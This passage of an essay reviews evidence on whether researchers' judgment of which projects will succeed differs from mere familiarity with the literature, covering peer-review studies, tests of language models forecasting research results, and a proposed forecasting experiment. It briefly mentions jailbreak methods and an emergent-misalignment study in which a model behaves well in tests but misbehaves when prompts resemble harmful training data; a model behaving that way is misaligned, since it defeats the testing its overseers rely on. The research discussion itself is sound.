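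Boudreau and colleagues also found that scores rose slightly with a proposal's novelty at first, but fell for the most novel proposals. This could be a bias against unfamiliar ideas, or it could be an accurate judgment, since very novel projects may fail more often. The team says it can't rule out the second explanation. The average penalty also doesn't show whether anyone could pick out the few unusual proposals that would succeed, which is what a funder would want from a reviewer with taste. A well-read person can recognise that an idea is new without knowing whether it will work.

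### Two committees at a machine learning conference

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, judge finished papers, but their field is closer to alignment research than medicine is. When Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference's programme, they sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

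| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each accepted only about half of the other's choices. If they had picked papers at random at the same rates, about 11 papers would have been accepted by both committees, rather than 22. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference, where about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

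Cortes and Lawrence then modelled each review score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers recognised, the reviewer's harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores. That need not be a fault. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, and that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better if they make different ones.

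Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could find elsewhere, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

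Range restriction probably explains part of this contrast, because nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, while the rejected papers' scores ranged from very low to almost high enough for acceptance. The better rejected papers may also have been published in more prominent venues, which would have brought them extra citations. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, so differences in venue prestige can't have affected their correlation.

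Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact. These answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers, so asking about impact directly helped a little. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

Reviewers' fluency in the literature is another possible explanation. The form reserved the highest confidence rating for reviewers who were certain of their evaluation and "very familiar with the relevant literature". More reviewers will be familiar with the literature on a popular topic, and papers on popular topics get more citations. If so, reviewers' familiarity with the subject could have predicted citations better than their opinions of the papers did.

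### Rejected papers that became highly cited

The best-known example of reviewers missing successful work is from medical journals. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals, 808 of which were eventually published. The manuscripts that editors and reviewers liked better generally got more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

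The rejection of all 14 is no evidence that journals are biased against outstanding papers, because the journals rejected nearly everything. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blog post replying to the study, points out that they accepted only 6.2% of submissions. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected all 14 about 40% of the time (0.938^14). That falls to about a third if we count only the manuscripts that were published somewhere, since the others had little chance of being cited.

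This is some evidence that the journals were not very good at spotting future hits. If they had accepted future hits 20% of the time, about three times their usual rate, they would have had only about a 4% chance of rejecting all 14. This overstates the case a little, because Clancy notes that the journals accepted the 15th most-cited paper, so the count stops just before their first success. Some rejections may also have had nothing to do with quality. A journal for practising doctors might reasonably turn down an excellent study of laboratory methods.

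*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* describes other problems with comparing the citations of accepted and rejected papers. Rejected papers come out later, often after their writers have improved them in response to reviews, and in journals that may bring them less attention. Comparing rejected papers with one another is safer. DellaVigna, who helped run the key-pressing experiment, did this with David Card using about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals. Clancy reports that rejected papers with better reviews later got more citations.

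### What the outcomes leave out

None of these outcomes is the payoff that a funder ultimately cares about.

| Evidence | Later outcome | What the outcome leaves out | How the analysis handled reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Agha | Publications, citations and patents | Patients' health; useful findings that few people cite | Adjusted for applicants' records and institutions |
| Li | Citations of matching papers published within about a year | Slow projects; research that changed direction | Compared applicants cited by equal numbers of reviewers |
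| Boudreau and colleagues | None | Whether the proposals worked | Hid applicants' names |
| Cortes and Lawrence | Citations after seven years | Use in industry and public policy | No adjustment |
| Siler and colleagues | Citations | Value to a journal's own readers | No adjustment |

Publication counts reward researchers who split one finding across several papers. Patents are closer to practical value because they show that somebody saw a commercial use for the work, but they miss discoveries that nobody can sell. Citations may miss a negative result that persuades others to drop a bad idea, because people who abandon a line of research have no reason to write papers about it. Reviewers can also raise the citations of work they support, much as a respected researcher's endorsement can help an agenda succeed.

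Li and Agha come closest to separating reviewers' judgment of a project from the applicant's reputation while also tracking how the project turned out. About three quarters of the relationship between scores and citations remained after their adjustments. But reputation includes things they could not count, such as impressive talks, a famous supervisor or a colleague's private praise. Two of NIH's five review criteria are the investigator and the research environment, so reputation is supposed to influence the scores. Boudreau and colleagues removed names but did not track how the projects turned out. None of these studies combines anonymous proposals with outcomes, so the relationship that Li and Agha found could still partly reflect who was applying.

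Reviewers may also pay little attention to the choice of question. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic of 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*, which found no significant relationship between reviewers' scores and later citations. Only about 20% of the reviewers' positive comments and 6% of their negative ones concerned the choice of topic. Most comments were general impressions or remarks about the soundness of the argument. A reviewer could be excellent at finding flaws in an argument but have no particular skill at judging which questions are worth asking.

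The NIH data also cannot show which individual reviewers have good taste, because the agency destroys the record of each person's scores after the meeting. Li's draft does report large differences in how well committees chose projects, and those differences persisted over time. Luck alone would not produce persistent differences, so some committees may have been more skilful. But each committee covers its own subject, and good projects may be easier to recognise in some subjects than in others.

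## What language models that have read the literature can predict

Language models' scores are a useful fluency baseline for researchers, because the models are trained on far more papers than anyone has read but have rarely chosen a project and found out a year later whether it was a good choice. The baseline is imperfect because developers also train recent models by trial and error on coding and mathematics, which may inform some of their predictions about which experiments work.

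### Picking the better of two AI methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues tested whether language models can tell which of two AI methods performed better, such as which of two jailbreaking methods gets past a model's refusals more often. Both methods in a pair came from the same conference paper, and the descriptions left out the results. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method that came out after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of the team's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

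GPT-4.1 was right about 51% of the time, even when it could search for earlier papers and read summaries of them. After Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it was right 77% of the time. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research.

The 51% was scored under a strict rule. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that random guessing scores about 25% under this rule, not 50%. A model that always picked the first method would score zero. If, for example, GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 20% of the pairs,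 it was consistently right on 51% and consistently wrong on 29%, so 64% of its consistent answers were right. Untrained models may therefore be better at predicting than the 51% suggests.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. About two thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are about 34% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 78% for the system. The seven-pair gap could be luck, although the system was scored by a stricter rule.

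The team also picked the best of the five experts on each topic after seeing the answers, and together these people were right on 60% of the pairs. This is no evidence that any of them had individual taste, because if five people toss coins to answer nine questions, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. The experts' answers were not fully independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but the conclusion still holds. The experts didn't share much of an opinion either. Each agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

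One reading of the jump from 51% to 77% is that the literature contains enough information to predict many results. The 6,000 training pairs all came from published papers, so a person could in principle have learned the same patterns from them. If so, the fluency baseline for these questions is 77%, and a researcher who scores 70% has shown no taste beyond what published work can teach.

On the other interpretation, wide reading without feedback on outcomes was not enough. GPT-4.1 had probably seen many of the older papers before its extra training, but had not learned from them how to pick winners. It improved when it had to choose before seeing the answer. The two interpretations can both be true. The patterns may be in the literature, but people who read a paper straight through, results included, never have to use them to make a prediction. A student who covers up the results and guesses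 first might learn more.

The trained system may still have learned something shallower than judgment. For instance, researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so a model could do well by favouring whatever seems newer. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether or not the newer method had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method did not mislead it much. They then used a language model to propose other shortcuts, and tested the system against 289 of them, using pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. Its accuracy fell below 62% for 34 of these shortcuts, including a preference for more specialised methods.

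Mule and colleagues got a similar improvement with a much smaller model. Training on the outcomes of pairs from public leaderboards in language processing raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without this training. Much of the benefit carried over to other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. There, the small model scored at most 13% before training, and its best trained version scored 49%. Part of that gain probably came from giving the same answer in both orders, since the model had scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 also shrank to three points. Some of what it learned may therefore apply only to language processing, but the pairs from other areas also included close contests, which may have been harder for any judge.

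### Learning from records of experiments

Newer models do better without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five of them on 269 ideas for changing a machine-learning program, such as averaging its predictions with those of a second model. The models saw the program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. The actual score changes accounted for about half the variation in its predictions. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time.

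All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This miscalibration does little harm to someone who only wants to choose the best idea. Under a simple statistical model, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would on average deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

Choosing research is harder than this test in at least two ways. The tasks were old public competitions, so the models had probably read about what worked in them. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, to get a good spread of outcomes. A researcher usually chooses among ideas that somebody expects to help, where the direction of the effect is less obvious. The test included no human forecasters, so we don't know how an experienced engineer would have done.

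In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's predictions improve when it sees the results of related experiments. They collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, most of them about training small language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of new experiments, with and without records from the same setting. On average over five settings, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with them.

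The records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the team compared 13 models, whose correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Even the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them. Records also helped much more than longer reasoning. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

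Records from other settings also helped, though less, raising the average correlation across five settings from 0.63 to 0.73. General knowledge still mattered. For example, one simple rule predicted each result from the most similar past experiments. It predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, would help a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 on the team's measure, close to the 0.035 decline that Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

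These results favour the view that reading needs to be combined with feedback. They also suggest that an experienced researcher may have knowledge that a well-read outsider lacks. Most laboratories never publish most of their experiments, so someone who remembers 300 of them knows things that nobody can learn from papers. This knowledge would count as research taste if it led to better choices, and it would be unusually easy to pass on, since a colleague could acquire much of it by reading the laboratory's records. But a computer could score all of the experiments behind these results, and no similar record of outcomes exists for choices between alignment agendas.

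### Recognising real results in neuroscience

An earlier and better-known comparison seemed to show models beating experts without special training. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test made from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each abstract to change the result but not the background or methods, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The task was to pick the original.

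The 171 neuroscientists who took the test were right 63% of the time, and the language models averaged 81%. The human figure rose to 66% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item were counted. Luo and colleagues used the probability a model gave to each successive word to measure how surprising each version was to it, and counted the less surprising version as its choice, so the models didn't have to answer in words.

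The team checked for memorisation in several ways and found no sign of it. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the changed result, so they were also using the background and methods. But extra training on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of neuroscience papers improved one model by only three percentage points, far less than GPT-4.1 later gained on AI methods from training on outcomes.

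Later work cast doubt on how much scientific judgment the test requires. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), by some of the same researchers, reports that models trained on backward text also excelled at BrainBench. Backward text puts an experiment's conclusion before its methods, whereas a scientist predicting a result starts from the methods. The finding shows that a high score doesn't require reasoning from an experiment's design to its outcome. The models may still have learned something about the brain, since backward text contains the same associations.

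Wen and colleagues call BrainBench easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80% on it. The test-taker chooses between two finished abstracts, one of them altered, and the altered passage may fit its surroundings slightly less well. A researcher deciding whether to run an experiment has no finished abstract to inspect.

Models did far worse on *SciPredict*, which tests predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences. They were right 14% to 26% of the time, about as often as human experts. But the experts were more accurate when they were more confident, while the models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. An expert's confident prediction was therefore much more useful than a model's for deciding which experiments to skip.

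### Ideas that researchers carried out

All these tests use experiments that somebody had already thought worth running. To compare ideas fairly, someone has to carry them out without first choosing the ones they like. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to do this. Each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method.

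Reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 in an earlier study. New reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

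The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone carried them out, and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The final differences are not statistically significant if each project counts once, so the experiment does not show that the human ideas were better.

This is the closest thing in the literature to a case of reviewers mistaking fluency for taste. Expert reviewers were impressed by the AI ideas on paper but liked them much less after seeing results. In most cases, scores before the work correlated only weakly with scores after it, and for the AI ideas' excitement scores the correlation was moderately negative. A funder who backed the AI proposals rated most exciting would have done slightly worse than one who picked at random.

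The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and considered how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they looked at the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they could have spotted in the proposal. Some AI ideas included ambitious studies with native speakers or experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic ratings to save time and money. When Si and colleagues removed the six ideas with such changes, their conclusions stayed the same.

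The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, though of completed work. The AI ideas lost a point on novelty even though the methods had not changed, so disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of the rest of the work. All the ideas were also about new ways of prompting language models, which are quick to test. Reviewers might be better or worse at judging a two-year interpretability project.

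Wen and colleagues used 35 of these projects to test their trained system on unpublished work. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat the standard method the researchers had compared it with. It was right on 21 of the 33 pairs that did not tie, or 64%. This is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 80%, so the result could be luck.

### Predicting citations

Few teams can pay for thousands of hours of research to find out which ideas work, so tests of taste in models often use a proxy outcome that is already available. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They made 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, and trained models to pick the more cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts.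 Their best model was right 82.7% of the time on one test and 83.1% on papers published the year after its training data ended.

GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6% on the first test. So a model trained on a wide literature needs little or no extra feedback to predict citations, whereas GPT-4.1 needed thousands of outcomes to predict which method would work. We would expect this if citations largely follow the popularity of topics, which any fluent reader knows. In one example from Tong and colleagues, their model chose a paper partly because its topic was more general and would stay relevant longer in a fast-moving field. That may be a sensible reason, but it concerns what other researchers will want to read. The abstracts also usually state what a paper found, which nobody knows when choosing a project.

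Models seem to do much worse without these advantages. In an early test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to predict how 38 papers ranked by how quickly they gathered citations. All the papers were about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, so knowing which topics are popular was little help. All three models did poorly when given descriptions that left out the results. When Gemini saw the papers' full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. The sample was small, though, and included only papers with at least 20 citations, which also made the papers harder to tell apart.

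Models may be worst at predicting the papers that matter most. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) tested how well models could forecast the number of citations AI papers would receive in their first year, and the errors were largest for highly cited papers. A model can therefore be right about most pairs and still miss the few papers a funder would most like to have backed.

Some benchmarks measure things even less related to the quality of the research. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers on a "taste" index in which citations count for 29.5%, the journal's prestige for 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team for 10.1%. A model can match the index better by recognising that a paper has many authors in several countries. That may help predict how much attention the paper gets, but it is no evidence that the question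 was worth asking.

### Predicting what researchers did next

Another way to test models is to compare their proposals with what human researchers went on to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from them. They compared the proposals with papers that people published in those areas in 2026, looking at which earlier work each document cited and whether documents resembled one another in problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

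The human papers also differed a lot from one another, so the team used the similarity among them as the standard. On average, the proposals reached 26% of that standard for citations and 18% for ideas. The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches or plans. Giving them more information about the field, or collecting many more proposals, did little to narrow the gap.

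The agents could have matched few of the next year's papers because they had poor taste or because they had good ideas nobody else was pursuing. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably weaker on average.

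The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents. Researchers rarely write up ideas that fail, so most of the human papers described ideas that had held up in experiments, while nobody had tested the agents' proposals. People working in 2026 could also read each other's new papers, which the agents could not. And the experts were judging how well they expected each idea to work, which Si's reviewers had done badly. Even so, the models came closest to people on presentation, the part of a proposal that fluency helps with most.

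In July 2026, a group of researchers ran a similar test on four recent alignment papers, hiding everything except each paper's main finding. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper, and another model checked whether any of them matched the hidden experiments. Together, the models found all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another and 7 of 9 in a third, but only 2 of 7 in the last. The strength of the model made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more of the experiments than the newer Claude Fable 5 on all four papers, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

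The difficult paper was a follow-up to the work on emergent misalignment. It showed that a model can behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Five of the hidden experiments involved inoculation prompting, telling a model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so without that instruction. None of the models connected the paper's finding to this technique. Seeing the connection may have taken real taste, but the paper could also have been just as good without it. The scoring gave no credit for other proposals from the models that looked sensible, such as asking a tester who had not seen the training data to find the prompts that set off the bad behaviour.

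The group also asked each model whether it recognised the papers, and concluded that Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of them. A reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 had come out in October 2025, two months before the paper. One of the researchers admitted the mistake and suggested that the models had hallucinated recognising it.

As another check, he gave each model only a paper's title and asked who wrote it. No model could name any of the disputed paper's authors. But three models named four of the emergent misalignment follow-up's five authors, most likely because the same people had written the original paper. A well-read person could make the same guess without having seen the follow-up, so this check partly measures fluency. The reader suggested asking models to recall a paper's details and comparing their answers with those of a model trained before the paper came out.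 He and the reader agreed that memorisation had probably not affected the main results, and the reader was more worried about how few papers the test used. Interviewers who test applicants on recent research face a similar problem, since an applicant who suggests the right experiment may have already read about it.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a simpler choice. They took 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. One step in each pair was recommended by the paper's authors, and the other came from a similar paper. Eight models were given each pair in both orders, and they picked the authors' step both times for between 45% and 67.5% of the pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. Ten people, who saw 23 of the pairs in only one order, picked the authors' step in 58 of 95 answers,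 or 61%.

Always picking the option worded more like the project description requires no knowledge of research, yet it would have scored higher than any of the models. That option was the authors' step in 64 of the 80 pairs, so this rule would score 80%, and it would give the same answer in either order. People scored 61% on a subset of the pairs, so we can't compare the two figures directly, but their score is no evidence that they were using anything better than the rule.

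Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct. This matters because researchers naturally recommend next steps that resemble what they have just done, so it is possible to score highly on such a test by staying close to the current project, as the rule did with its 80%. Someone who thinks the project has reached a dead end and picks a different direction would lose points, even if they were right. Only the 16 pairs where the rule fails could show that someone had noticed more than similar wording. Even on those pairs, a right answer would show only that they agreed with the authors, because nobody has carried out both steps to see which one turned out better.

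## A test that could separate taste from fluency

A test that could separate taste from fluency would ask researchers and well-read outsiders to forecast the results of the same alignment projects. Teams would then have to carry out every project, including the ones nobody liked. No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have tried parts of it. Wu (2024), in *Predicting Progress*, describes a pilot by the Federation of American Scientists and Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Twenty experts each reviewed one of five life-science proposals, estimating the chance that the project would reach each of two milestones and how much it would matter if it did. Reviewers new to this method managed it without extra help. But the pilot had no control group, and nobody judged more than one proposal, so it could not show who forecasts best.

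### Choosing and running the projects

The organisers would first collect short proposals for alignment experiments that nobody has begun, so that no person or model could have seen the results. Each proposal would include its question, method, cost and the existing method it has to beat. This detail matters because the reviewers in Wu's pilot who lacked confidence in their numbers mostly blamed proposals with too little detail about methods.

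The organisers would then pair proposals on the same topic that need similar amounts of work. A pair might contain two ways of detecting whether a model is hiding its aims, each needing about 100 hours. Without pairing, someone could do well by always choosing the proposal on the more popular topic or the larger project. An editor would remove names and rewrite both proposals in the same style, and a coin toss would decide which one to call A.

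Before anyone makes a forecast, the organisers would also decide what counts as success. For example, a project could get 0 if its method fails to beat the existing one, 1 if it succeeds, and 2 if it also succeeds on a model the team has never used. The project with the higher mark in each pair would win. Success here means a good result on a measurable task, which is much less than lowering risk from AI.

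Each participant would write down the probability that A will beat B, with reasons. The reasons help show whether someone was right by accident. If a researcher expects a detector to fail because it relies on the wording of its training prompts, the team can check whether that is why it failed. Everyone should judge every pair, since people could otherwise pick the easy ones, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out. The organisers should pay people in proportion to their Brier scores rather than give the winner a prize. MacKay explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that a contestant in second or third place can improve their chance of winning by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe.

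Teams would then receive projects at random and would never see the forecasts. Projects with poor forecasts would be carried out too, which avoids range restriction, and a famous forecaster's approval could not bring a project extra staff. Si and colleagues have shown that researchers will accept random assignment if they can choose the topic. But of the 66 people they signed up, only 43 finished. One dropped out because the assigned idea was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons. A larger study would need replacement teams, because people may be quicker to abandon a project that is going badly, and its failure would then be missing from the data.

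A good idea can also lose because a weaker team carried it out. Si and colleagues checked for this by having reviewers rate the quality of the code and how faithfully it followed the proposal, and the ratings were nearly identical for human and AI ideas. AI agents could do some of the work more uniformly. When Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 machine-learning ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result with either model. The exceptions included open-ended ideas that left important choices to whoever carried them out, as many alignment proposals do.

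Finally, judges who know neither the forecasts nor the names would mark each project by the criteria fixed at the start.

### Controls for fluency

Every participant would take a quiz on the alignment literature, covering what the main papers found, what critics said about them and what most researchers think. But a quiz tests memory, and some people remember papers without being able to use them.

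The study therefore also needs well-read people who do no research, such as grant-makers and journalists who follow the field. The organisers would match them to researchers with similar quiz scores. If the researchers still forecast better, having read more is not the only reason.

The last control is a language model that gets the same papers as the people. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), human participants and GPT-4o forecast 100 advances in AI from the same evidence. The people were right on 73.0% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 52.5%. Many of the advances had already happened, so participants had to skip any they recognised. Unpublished projects would make this unnecessary. A current model would be much harder to beat. Models tend to approve proposals too readily, according to research cited in *rTaste*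 (2026), but this does little harm when they have to choose between two.

### What the researcher's forecast adds

A researcher could be right less often than the model and still know something it doesn't capture, so comparing their accuracy isn't enough. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, yet the physicians' decisions contained information that the score lacked. Alur and colleagues tested for this by pairing patients who looked almost the same to the score and randomly swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians had known nothing extra, the swapped decisions would have fitted the outcomes about as well as the real ones, but they fitted worse.

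A regression, which estimates how much weight each source of information deserves, can answer the same question about researchers:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b×R + c×M + d×Q + e×(R×Q)

P is the probability that project A wins. R and M are the researcher's and the model's forecasts, converted to the same logarithmic scale as the left-hand side, so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1. Q is the researcher's quiz score minus the average score.

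The coefficient b measures incremental validity, which is how much the researcher's forecast adds to the model's. Suppose b is 0.5, the model's forecast is 50%, and a researcher with an average quiz score forecasts 73%. If a is zero, the best estimate is about 62%. The coefficient d should be close to zero, because which project is called A was decided by a coin flip, which a researcher's reading can't affect. The quiz matters through e, which is positive if the forecasts of better-read people deserve more weight. Since many people judge each pair, the analysis must not treat their answers as separate outcomes.

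Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, used a simpler regression of this kind to compare forecasts of economic growth. If b is zero, the researcher may be guessing, or may know a great deal that the model's predictions already reflect. The regression can't separate the contributions of two forecasters who give nearly the same answers, as happened with two of Fair and Shiller's commercial forecasters. A narrow interval around zero means that the researcher adds little to this model on projects like these, whereas a wide one means that the study was too small to show whether the researcher adds anything.

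Negative coefficients can also be misleading. Suppose the model's forecast reflects everything in the literature, and the researcher's forecast reflects all of that plus some extra knowledge, but gives the extra knowledge only a third of the weight it deserves. The best combination triples the researcher's forecast and subtracts twice the model's, so the model gets a coefficient of −2 even though nothing is wrong with its forecast.

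A positive b might reflect fluency that the controls missed. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and drownings in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. When they controlled for the recorded temperature in simulated data, the link between sales and drownings disappeared. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, much of the link remained. A short quiz is a similarly rough measure of fluency.

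This would matter if the organisers tested whether people's scores in one round predict their scores in the next, after controlling for the quiz. Suppose fluency explains the whole relationship. With 300 participants, correlations of 0.4 and measures with a reliability of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that an analyst would wrongly find a separate skill 19% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Raising the reliability to 0.8 reduces this to 9%. More participants make the problem worse, because a larger study is more likely to detect the fluency that the quiz missed. The organisers should therefore use a long quiz and a statistical model that accounts for the quiz's measurement error.

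The language model's forecast is also only a rough measure of what the literature implies, since the model may have processed a paper without picking up its main point. Adding the well-read group's average forecast to the regression would help. If b then stayed clearly positive, fluency would be a much less likely explanation.

Analysts can also create apparent skill by accident. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (Ni, Medda and Okhrati, 2026) shows that ranking forecasts and outcomes against the same set of comparison cases can make them look related, because quirks of those cases affect both rankings. In 1,000 trials with no real relationship, this method falsely detected a relationship 402 times, compared with 41 times when the two rankings used separate comparison cases.

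Even real extra knowledge may not change a funder's decision. Suppose a funder supports only projects with at least a 50% chance of success. If the model gives a project 20% and a researcher's opinion correctly raises this to 35%, the forecast improves but the funder still rejects the project. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found many such cases when they combined a model's readings of chest X-rays with radiologists' opinions. They looked at the cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most. The radiologist's opinion made no difference to the best action in 97% of these cases when the decision threshold was five in six, and in 11% when it was one in two. Choosing between paired projects resembles using the one-in-two threshold, so extra knowledge should often change the choice. A funder who requires a high chance of success would benefit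 less from the same researcher's opinion.

### How many pairs the study needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. In the formulas below, these choices appear as 0.84 and 1.96. If researchers pick the better project 60% of the time, telling this apart from guessing takes:

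n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 pairs

Beating a coin is not evidence of taste, however. Suppose the well-read outsiders are right 55% of the time, and that the two groups judge separate pairs. The study then needs:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.6 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530 pairs

The required sample is much larger mainly because the gap is half the size, and halving a gap quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Comparing two uncertain figures, rather than one uncertain figure with a known 50%, doubles the required sample.

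Judging the same pairs can reduce the number. A pair that both groups get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to show which group is better. If exactly one group is right on a share s of the pairs, the study needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s ÷ (0.6 − 0.55)²

The table also gives a rough cost per project. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, $600 for finishing and $50 for each review, so 103 hours of work and four reviews come to about $2,860.

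| Comparison | Pairs in total | Projects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against guessing | 194 | 388 | $1.1 million |
| 60% against 55%, separate pairs | 3,060 | 6,120 | $17.5 million |
| Same pairs, unrelated errors (s = 49%) | 1,540 | 3,080 | $8.8 million |
| Same pairs, s = 20% | 630 | 1,260 | $3.6 million |
| Same pairs, s = 10% | 310 | 620 | $1.8 million |

These costs leave out computing and the forecasters' time, and experienced alignment researchers would probably want more than $20 an hour. At half an hour a pair, even 194 pairs would take each forecaster 97 hours.

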